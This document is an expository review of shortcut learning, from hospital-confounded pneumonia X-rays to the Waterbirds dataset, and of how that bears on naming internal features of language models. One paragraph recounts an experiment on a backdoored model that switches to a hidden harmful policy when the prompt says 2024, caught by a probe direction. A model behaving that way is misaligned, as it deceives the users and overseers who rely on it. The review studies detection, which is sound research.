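# Shortcut learning as a precedent for internal concepts that match their labels only in-distribution

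## Shortcuts, internal features and the labels people give them

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning system scores well on its designers' test data by using a rule other than the one they wanted it to learn. A neural network (a program that learns its rules from examples) may seem to recognise cows when it is responding to the grass they stand on, or seem to find pneumonia on X-rays when it is responding to a metal token that marks the hospital. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected such cases and gave an account of them that later definitions build on.

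A similar question now arises about the insides of language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Interpretability researchers study what a network computes between its input and its output. They look for quantities inside a model that rise when the text has some property, and name them. Suppose a team collects a few hundred requests, half of them harmful, and finds a quantity that is high on nearly all the harmful ones and low on nearly all the rest. The team calls it "harm". If someone later types a harmful request in a language or slang that the sample did not contain, should the team expect the quantity to be high?

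The agreement on the sample is evidence only about requests like those in the sample. The quantity may track harm, but it may also track angry wording or mentions of weapons, if these occurred together with harm in those few hundred requests. The more rules that would have produced the same agreement, the less reason there is to trust the name on other kinds of requests.

### Four nested sets of decision rules

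A classifier implements a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to answers. Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible rules into four nested sets. The first contains every possible rule, most of them useless. The second contains the rules that give the right answers on the training data, including those that overfit and so fail on new examples of the same sort. The third contains only the rules that also pass a test on new data from the same source. The fourth contains the intended rule, the one the designers wanted, which keeps working when the data change. A shortcut is a rule in the third set but not the fourth. It works on data like the training data but fails on systematically different data where the intended rule would still work.

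Data are in-distribution when they come from the same process as the training data. In practice, researchers arrange this by randomly splitting one collection into training and test sets. Data are out-of-distribution, or under shift, when they come from a different process, so properties that occurred together in the training data may no longer do so. A cue is any property of an input that a rule can use, such as grass, a watermark or a turn of phrase.

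In the paper's worked example, a network classifies simple images as showing either a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, are always at the top left or bottom right. A rule that answers "star" whenever an image contains a white pixel is useless, because both shapes contain white pixels. Classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels or by location gets every training image right. These three rules would also do equally well on a random test split, because size and location follow the same pattern there.

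Geirhos and colleagues trained a network of three fully connected layers on these images. It easily classified new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance on images where location no longer correlated with shape. The network had learned to classify by location, whereas people typically classify the same images by shape. The location rule is not especially simple, since the network has to combine the object's vertical and horizontal positions to get the answer.

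The network could not have inferred from the training images that shape was the right answer. When several rules fit those images equally well, the network's architecture also affects which one it learns. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned the location rule. Testing under distribution shift exposes only the shortcuts that the shift breaks. Randomising the size of the objects defeats a rule that counts pixels, but not one that uses location.

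*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) defines shortcuts in terms of the task the designers intend. A correlation between the answer and any property irrelevant to that task is spurious, however strong it is, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The paper's running example is a model that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. If the designers want it to judge by the bird's own characteristics, a watery background is a spurious cue. If they had asked for the bird's habitat instead, the background would be relevant and the plumage would be spurious.

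They also separate correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do appear more often on water) from those that data collection creates, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. A sample of harmful requests can easily contain both kinds. Harmful requests plausibly mention weapons more often than harmless ones, whatever their source. If one small team wrote all the harmful requests in the sample, those requests will also share that team's style. Adding requests from more sources would dilute the style but do little to weaken the correlation with weapons.

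Naming an ability after the task that seemed to show it was a risk before machine learning existed. Geirhos and colleagues relay an anecdote, from a personal communication, about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing similar colours, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent colour discrimination disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

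### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer revises these lists, and the last layer produces a prediction of the next token. The lists in between are the model's activations, and people often call a single position in a list a neuron.

Labeling individual neurons works badly because a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes more features than it has neurons, so features have to share them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), stresses that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

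Researchers therefore often work with directions. A direction is a fixed list of weights, one for each position in the activation. Researchers take a reading along it by multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding the results. With an activation of (2, −1, 3) and a direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8), the reading is 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to such directions, so that the reading measures how strongly the concept is present and adding the direction to the activations pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list many counterexamples.

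A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for a large number of directions at once, without anyone having to say beforehand what they should stand for. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, and its decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large body of text. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z and drives most of them to zero, with the number λ setting how hard. Each activation then comes out as a sum of a few active units from a large stock, and each unit has its own direction. Nothing in this formula mentions a human concept. As *SAGE* (2025), a paper on the automatic explanation of such units, points out, people have to infer what a unit means after the training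 is over.

An internal feature is any quantity inside a network that people try to interpret, whether a neuron, a direction or an SAE unit. Barez and colleagues use "feature" more strictly, for a structure whose activation predicts a concept and causally influences behaviour that involves the concept. This standard is sensible, but people can name a candidate feature well before anyone has checked that it meets the standard.

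### How a feature gets its name

A label can be the word people give to a training example ("cow" for a photograph) or to an internal feature ("harm" for a direction). People choose a feature's label based on a sample of inputs, and this sample is analogous to a classifier's training data. New inputs are in-distribution or under shift relative to that sample, which may be far narrower than the text the model learned from.

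Researchers often find and name a feature by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a named property from activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. Researchers run human-labelled examples through the model, train the probe to predict the labels from the activations at some layer, and measure its accuracy on held-out examples. If the probe is linear, its weights form a direction, which researchers name after the property. But the held-out examples normally come from the same collection as the training examples, so good accuracy shows only that the probe's rule works on that distribution. The location rule for stars and moons also passed a test of this kind.

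Belinkov describes a check for probes that merely memorise. Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity, which tends to be high for linear probes. Barez and colleagues read high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. That seems too generous, because a shortcut cue correlates with the true labels but not with random ones, so a probe that relies on it will also show high selectivity.

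Subtraction is simpler still. Researchers average the activations over a set of examples with the property, average them over a set without it, and take the difference as the direction. If activations are roughly sums of feature directions φᵢ, each with some strength, then the difference is

Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) φᵢ

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average strengths of feature i in the two sets. Every feature whose average differs between the sets enters the result, in proportion to the difference. If the harmful requests are also longer and ruder, length and rudeness are in the direction that people go on to call "harm". Matched pairs, alike in everything except the property, would cancel these extras, so the name can be only as good as the matching.

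Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a planted backdoor. The model behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and switched to a hidden harmful policy when the year was 2024. The experimenters formed a direction from short contrasting dialogues, such as one in which the assistant answers "yes" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it answers "no". Readings along this direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random triggered input scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The experimenters attribute this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. So although the direction detected this backdoor very well, its score is weak evidence for naming it after the question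 about danger.

The units of a sparse autoencoder come without labelled examples, so people name them by looking at what activates them. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the two usual methods, which are collecting the passages on which a unit is most active and listing the output words that its direction promotes most. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from one of Anthropic's models. Willison's blog note on that paper quotes feature names including "sycophantic praise" and "sarcastic praise". Nobody can read the evidence for millions of units, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline in which language models write the descriptions and score them.

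The choice of passages is the weak point, because passages with the highest activations show only the extreme end of what a unit responds to, and a description that fits them may fit the middle of the range poorly. Paulo and colleagues give guidelines for descriptions that hold over a broader set of contexts. *SAGE* argues that descriptions written in a single pass often go untested and overlook units that respond to several distinct patterns. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that marking a feature as a "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective human decision.

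Designers can also fix the name first and train a unit to fit it. In the concept bottleneck models of Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), a network must first predict human concepts, such as the wing colour of a bird, and then derive its answer from those predictions alone. On bird photographs the average error on the concepts was about 3%, against about 9% for linear probes on an ordinary network. Training towards a name clearly helps, but it does not remove the ambiguity. Because the concept labels were noisy, the experimenters assigned them by species, so if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, all crows counted as black-winged. A unit for "black wings" could therefore match its training labels by recognising crows from their beaks. Koh and colleagues warn in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy on a skewed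 validation set.

A model may use a feature even if the feature's name doesn't fit. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) separately assess a feature's meaning, its faithfulness to the model's mechanism and its usefulness for changing behaviour. To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers add the corresponding direction to the activations, or remove it, and observe the output. A clear effect shows that the direction matters on the inputs they tried, but doesn't establish what it tracks on other inputs. Barez and colleagues report that directions extracted from one dataset often work less well on related tasks.

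### Readout error and model error

When a name fails under shift, the error may be in how people read the model or in the model itself. In a readout error, the probe or the name picks out the wrong quantity even though the model also represents the right one. Barez and colleagues mention a part-of-speech probe that actually tracks word frequency. The two are correlated in ordinary text, where words such as "the" and "of" are very common and most nouns are much rarer. If the model also represents part of speech, a text full of rare prepositions and everyday nouns would mislead the probe, but the model would still handle the grammar correctly. Better-chosen examples would fix the probe without any change to the model.

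In a model error, the model's own representation differs from the human concept. Image classifiers give clear examples because training assigns one output to each word, so nobody has to search for the "guitar" unit. Geirhos and colleagues show an abstract pattern that standard networks classify as a guitar with high certainty. Such networks also give this label to some images that look to people like white noise, airplanes or cats. Researchers have the right unit here, but it responds to something other than guitars, perhaps curved outlines and strings, so studying it more carefully would not remove the mismatch.

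Classifiers that rely on grass or hospital marks appear to be cases of model error, because the network itself uses the faulty rule. They are also relevant to readout error, because a probe is itself a classifier that takes activations as input instead of pixels. It can learn a shortcut even if the model being probed has not.

To tell the two errors apart, researchers can collect inputs on which the named feature fails and train a new probe on data that includes some of them. If a simple probe then succeeds on further inputs of that kind, the information was in the activations and the first readout missed it. The probe needs to be simple because a flexible one may compute the property from other cues. Barez and colleagues caution that low probe accuracy doesn't establish that a model fails to encode a property, since the probe may not be expressive enough to detect it. Researchers therefore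 also need evidence from the model's behaviour before attributing the error to the model.

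## Image classifiers found relying on backgrounds, watermarks and hospital marks

Geirhos and colleagues built the star-and-moon images so that location would predict the label. In most of the cases below, the cue was an unintended feature of photographs and medical images that people had collected for ordinary reasons. The classifiers did well on standard tests, and people discovered their reliance on these cues only by examining them more closely.

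### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, tested whether a network that detects pneumonia in one hospital's chest X-rays would also detect it in another's. They gathered 158,323 images: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. Software extracted the labels for the NIH and Mount Sinai images from radiologists' written reports, and people did the same for the Indiana images. These labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

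They trained one convolutional network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The scores below are AUCs, the same measure as the AUROC in the backdoor experiment, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
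| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of five comparisons, a network did significantly worse on images from an outside hospital than on new images from its own source. The NIH network lost accuracy at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network lost accuracy at the NIH, and the joint network fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. The other two comparisons tested the single-hospital networks in Indiana, and the differences could have been due to chance. But Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so a moderate fall would have been hard to detect.

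The joint network scored 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images, but 0.931 on the two sets mixed together. It could get the higher score by identifying which hospital an image came from, because the hospital alone is almost enough to score well on the mixture.

The pooled test set held 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At the rates above, about 2,870 of the Mount Sinai images and about 265 of the NIH images show pneumonia. So roughly 92% of the images with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of those without it do. A rule could ignore the lungs and give every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. If one image with pneumonia and one without are drawn at random, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from the NIH, and the rule ranks them correctly. There is about a 2% chance that the hospitals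 are reversed and the rule ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. The AUC is then about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ran this rule on the real test set. Within either hospital, the same rule would score 0.5.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to test whether it could identify the hospital an image came from. It was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%). Maps of the regions that influenced its predictions often highlighted a metal token, which technicians place on the patient to mark left or right and which looks different at different sites. But the token wasn't necessary. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each sufficient to identify the NIH with at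 least 95% certainty. Painting over the tokens would therefore have left other cues to the hospital, perhaps small differences in how each site processes or compresses its images.

Even a single hospital's X-rays contain such cues. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images afterwards.

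A high pooled score alone doesn't show that the joint network had learned the hospitals' pneumonia rates. The Mount Sinai network was trained without any NIH images, and its AUC also rose on the pooled images, to 0.862. It must have given Mount Sinai images higher scores on the whole, but perhaps only because those patients' lungs looked worse. Most of the Mount Sinai images were bedside scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

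In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varying only how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the same mixture but 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. If Mount Sinai patients had merely looked sicker, the score on the two hospitals' images should have been lower than with equal rates when nearly all the cases came from the NIH. It was higher, so the networks had learned to associate pneumonia with whichever hospital had more cases.

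The joint network's score of 0.931 on the pooled test overstated its ability to find pneumonia, which was modest even before the Indiana test. Its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its score within either of the hospitals it was trained on, and higher than the Indiana score of both single-hospital networks. In the experiment with artificial pneumonia rates, the shortcut does seem to have made the networks somewhat worse at finding pneumonia, since their Indiana scores dropped as the imbalance between hospitals grew. However, the confidence intervals for equal rates and for the worst case overlap.

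### Animals at unfamiliar camera sites

Wildlife researchers use camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Each camera's background hardly changes from one picture to the next. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 camera-trap images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animals. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and at nine sites not used in training.

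The network misclassified 19.06% of the animals at familiar sites and 41.04% at new ones. All the sites were in one region and the mix of species was similar in both test sets, so unfamiliar animals probably don't account for the difference. Training on more pictures from the familiar sites barely helped. With pictures cropped to the animal, accuracy at new sites was 80.6% when Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter of the available pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

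The suspected cue is the background, together with each site's lighting. Cropping the images to a box around the animal partially tests this. On cropped images, the network's error was 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping narrowed the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, so the scenery outside the box probably mattered, but the error still more than doubled at new sites. Some background remains inside the box, and lighting and viewpoint also differ between sites. In one failure shown in the paper, the network mistook a bobcat in an unusual pose for a raccoon. The experiment shows that the learned rule generalizes poorly to new sites, but not how much of the error comes from a background shortcut and how much from having seen too few bobcats.

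This paper also uses three photographs of cows to illustrate reliance on backgrounds. A commercial image-tagging service labeled a cow on a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two photographs of cows by the sea. These examples don't measure how often the problem occurs.

Locating animals generalised better to new sites than identifying them. A detector that only drew boxes around animals scored about 77% (mean average precision) at old sites and 71% at new ones. When it also used neighbouring frames from the same burst, it scored about 85% at both.

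Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" when a classifier is used in a different region. They attribute this to changed backgrounds and to species missing from the training data. Missing species are a separate problem from shortcuts, because even a network that classified animals purely by shape could not name a species it wasn't trained on. *WildIng* (2026) tests a recognition model on American images and on others from the African savanna.

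### A source tag on photographs of horses

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers long used to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a small line of text in a corner naming their source. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) found that one classifier with excellent test accuracy was using this text to recognise horses. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the statistics of small image patches.

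They discovered the tag with heatmaps made by layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the classifier's score among the pixels of an image. In some horse pictures, the largest shares went to the tag in the lower left corner. Cutting the tag out weakened the "horse" decision considerably, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of all the horse images by similarity and found four strategies. The classifier detected a horse with its rider, the wooden hurdles of a riding course, the tag on upright pictures, or the tag on wide ones. The first is close to the intended rule. The edits show what happens to individual images, so it is less clear how much accuracy the classifier would lose on photographs without tags. They warn that the classifier would probably miss horses in the real world, but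 this is a prediction.

A neural network that the experimenters fine-tuned on the same photographs did not rely on the tag, and its heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. But it used a different shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so a preparation step filled in the borders, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. The network relied on this blue border, and its output changed markedly when the experimenters filled the borders differently. They had missed the shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand, and found it with the grouping method.

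The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. Steinmann and colleagues recount that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

### Ink beside skin lesions

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested whether the ink affects a network that estimates the probability of melanoma. The network had learned from more than 120,000 images of skin lesions, and European regulators had approved it as a medical device. The test images showed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas), each photographed without ink and then with it. Because both photographs show the same lesion, they isolate the effect of the ink much better than images from two different hospitals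 could.

Without ink in the pictures, the network correctly classified 84.1% of the 107 harmless moles. With ink, it correctly classified 45.8%, and false alarms rose from 17 to 58. When the experimenters cropped the pictures to remove the ink, the figure was 97.2%, with three false alarms. The network detected 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 in the other two conditions. It did better on the cropped pictures than on the unmarked ones, which suggests that other things around the lesion had also caused errors.

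The AUC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922, because the ink raised scores for moles and melanomas alike. The network still ranked most melanomas above most moles, but far more moles crossed the threshold for an alarm, which the AUC does not measure.

Heatmaps also connected the blue markings with the false alarms. It is less certain why the network associated ink with melanoma. Winkler and colleagues suggest that markings may have been more common on melanomas in its training images, which is plausible because doctors mark what they intend to cut out.

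### COVID-19 X-rays from separate collections

In 2020 several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. The disease was new and images were scarce, so they typically took their positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding, because a network can predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the sources. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system can then learn to recognise datasets "instead of learning any true disease pathology".

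They followed the published methods. Their negative images came from the same NIH collection of 112,120 images that Zech and colleagues used, and their positive images from a repository of 408 that volunteers had gathered from journal figures and websites. The resulting networks did well on new images from these two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Spanish region of Valencia. Networks trained on the Valencian images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also did well on new images from their own source and badly on images from other sources.

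DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps to look for the cues. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often they highlighted the image's edges, its left-right markers, or arrows drawn on it. The researchers also trained networks to repaint negative images as positive ones and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs, so the images did contain real signs of disease that a classifier could learn, but they also changed the markers and borders.

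To confirm that these cues affected the predictions, they edited the X-rays, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had edited photographs. They swapped the left-right markers between one healthy patient's X-ray and one infected patient's. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the healthy patient, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

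Unlike the earlier cases, these experiments show that some shortcuts keep working at a new hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both familiar and outside hospitals, and the difference in positioning between infected and healthy patients appeared in both datasets. If such a cue is associated with the disease in both places, a network that relies on it will pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The loss of half their performance supports part of that conclusion, but the rest depends on the edits and the shared cues, which don't yield a percentage.

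Zech and colleagues mention a similar danger with collapsed lungs. Many X-rays with this diagnosis show the chest drain used to treat it. A network could learn to detect drains and score well at every hospital, but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

### The husky, the wolf and the tanks

Two other stories often appear beside these cases, and neither is a report of an accidental failure.

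Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They wanted to test whether people would notice the fault when an explanation method showed them which parts of the image had influenced the classifier, and almost everyone did. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on gwern.net, quotes their statement that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", as well as a 2017 article that retold the experiment as an accident. The case belongs with experiments in which researchers add a cue, such as a watermark, themselves.

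In the second, older story, the army trains a network to spot tanks among trees. The network passes a test on fresh photographs, but then someone realises that it has learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The essay collects many versions, which differ in nearly every detail. The cue may be the weather, the time of day, the development of the film or the trees, and the task may be to find hidden tanks, to separate American tanks from Russian ones, or to separate real tanks from plywood copies. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told the story as fact in 2011. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has used it in arguments about the goals of AI systems, noted that he had never found an original source.

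Nobody else seems to have found a report of the tank experiment either. *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, traces the story in print to a 1992 paper called "What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do". The passage from that paper in *Detecting Tanks* already introduces the story as a "legend". The essay on gwern.net concludes that the events probably never happened. Its best guess is that the story grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a 1960s conference about some early neural network research, and that the researchers had assembled their photographs in a way that avoided the problem. This reconstruction is uncertain, but with no report, no named team and no consistent account of the cue, the tank story shouldn't count as evidence.

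### Vision-language models

The classifiers described so far date from 2020 or earlier, and each learned a narrow task from one or a few image collections. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, learn from vast and varied data without a fixed set of labels. One might expect this training to make them rely less on accidental cues.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in such models by examining their mistakes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice image questions from existing tests, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then judged that a misleading cue might explain 1,717 of these errors, and human reviewers agreed on 194 of them. In a typical case, a person is holding an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

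For each of these questions they generated ten new images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the cue present. This last filter is rather loose, because with only ten images on each side a 30-point difference will sometimes arise by chance, and requiring it from only one of three models makes that more likely.

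Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models on the 124 original images, where guessing would have scored 40.7%. The best models scored 37.9% and the worst 15.3%, although the same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. OpenAI's o3 scored 85.5% on the ordinary questions and 29.0% on the original images. Scores below guessing make sense because the cue draws models to a particular wrong answer. On the generated images with the cue, scores ranged from 23% to 51%.

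GPT-4o's score is low because the questions were selected from ones it had failed. The results from the other 14 models are more informative. These models come from several developers and fail on many of the same images, which suggests that they share the underlying associations. Not all 124 involve shortcuts in the sense used here. One category, visual resemblance, includes mistaking a mannequin for a real person, an error that someone using the right rule can also make.

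Warning the models helped somewhat. When the prompt told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading cues before answering, its accuracy rose from 16% to 42%, about the level of guessing. Additional training helped more. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on generated images containing some of the cues and tested it on real images containing others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but it did about 14% worse on ordinary questions. They explain this drop by saying that the shortcuts had helped the model answer those questions correctly. That seems reasonable, since a model that infers rain from an umbrella will usually be right.

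So training on broad data had not removed the problem by the middle of 2025. The scores for these 15 models can't show whether later models will do better or worse. In radiology, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still lists shortcut learning as a major reason why so few of the COVID-19 models were fit for clinical use. It adds that the problem extends beyond COVID-19 and particular network designs, and that more data doesn't necessarily help. It bases these claims on earlier studies rather than new measurements.

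### How researchers found these cases

Several well-documented cases prove that a classifier can pass an ordinary test while using the wrong rule. They don't show how common such classifiers are, because researchers tend to investigate where they already suspect a problem and rarely publish a paper about a network that turns out to use the intended rule. DeGrave and colleagues, for instance, chose the COVID-19 networks because the way others had assembled the data seemed likely to encourage shortcuts.

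A fairer method is to apply the same check to several datasets, whether or not they look suspicious. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* comes closer to this. It tested detectors for particular cues, such as image sharpness and contrast, on four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. Sharpness and contrast separated infected patients from the others in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in the three collections assembled by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues took their Valencian COVID-positive X-rays from one of those three, and their networks still failed. However, their negatives came from a different collection, and a clean result applies only to the cues tested, so a detector for sharpness would not reveal a left-right marker.

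The SpuriVerse numbers look more like a rate, because Yang and colleagues started from a large pool of questions and counted the cases that remained after filtering. The 124 cases are about 1% of GPT-4o's errors and 0.2% of all the questions. But the reviewers could accept only cues they recognised, so they would have missed a hospital's compression settings. No one examined the 44,686 questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, either. A model that answers "rain" because of an umbrella is right whenever it is raining, so most uses of a shortcut never show up as errors. Selective publication makes shortcuts look more common than they are, undetected shortcuts make them look rarer, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

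All of these confirmations also depended on someone knowing the right answer for the changed images. Biologists had named the animals at the new camera sites, a mole is still a mole after a doctor draws beside it, and a Ferrari is clearly not a horse. The X-rays are less clear-cut because the Mount Sinai software counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Part of the difference between hospitals may therefore come from different standards for labeling pneumonia. DeGrave and colleagues checked for a similar problem by counting Valencian patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the image, and the loss of performance remained. A team testing a feature named "harm" on unfamiliar requests would likewise first have to decide which of those requests are harmful.

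## Experiments in which the shortcut was planted

In the hospital case, the X-rays contained several cues, and researchers had to work out after training which the networks had used. Experimenters who plant a shortcut in the training data know both the shortcut cue and the intended one. They can choose how often each cue agrees with the label and make test examples in which the two disagree. This lets them measure how much a network relies on each cue and check whether it has learned anything about the intended one.

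### Waterbirds

The most widely used dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images show photographed birds placed on landscapes from another collection, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images consist of 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so the background matches the bird in about 95% of the images in each class.

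A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, correctly classified 97.3% of new images from the same mixture as the training set, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst. This second figure is called worst-group accuracy, and most later work also reports it. Average accuracy barely reflects such failures because the rare groups are so small. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so getting 40% of them wrong would lower average accuracy by less than half a point.

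The network classified all the training images correctly, including the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues made it harder to fit the training images exactly, by strongly penalising large weights, worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% on those images and 21.3% on new ones. When they stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was about 7% on both. Average accuracy on new images stayed above 93% each time. This suggests that the network learned the background rule first and then largely memorised the exceptions, which didn't help it much with new exceptions.

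The remedy was to minimise the loss on the group with the highest current loss, instead of the average loss. Combined with the stronger penalty or early stopping, this raised worst-group accuracy to about 85%, but the method requires a group label for every training image.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, varied the share of exceptions in Waterbirds. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, and tested it on the same birds against both backgrounds, so any difference in accuracy comes from the background. With no correlation in training, it recognised 83% of waterbirds on water and 84% on land. With 5% exceptions, these figures were 91% and 46%, and with no exceptions, 94% and 22%. A network that used only the background would have scored zero on land, so even the network trained without exceptions had learned something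 about birds.

### Which cue a network uses

In Waterbirds, the bird always agrees with the label and the background agrees only 95% of the time, so reliability can't explain why networks use the background so much. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, or how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract and use it.

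To vary the two separately, they generated artificial inputs from two hidden numbers, a shortcut cue z_s and an intended cue z_c. The sign of each agrees with the label with a chosen probability, its predictivity. The network receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions and α_s and α_c set the size of each cue. Raising α_s makes the shortcut cue larger in the input without making it more informative. Even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut cue to some extent, because it carries some information, so Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a trained network relied on it than that ideal classifier did.

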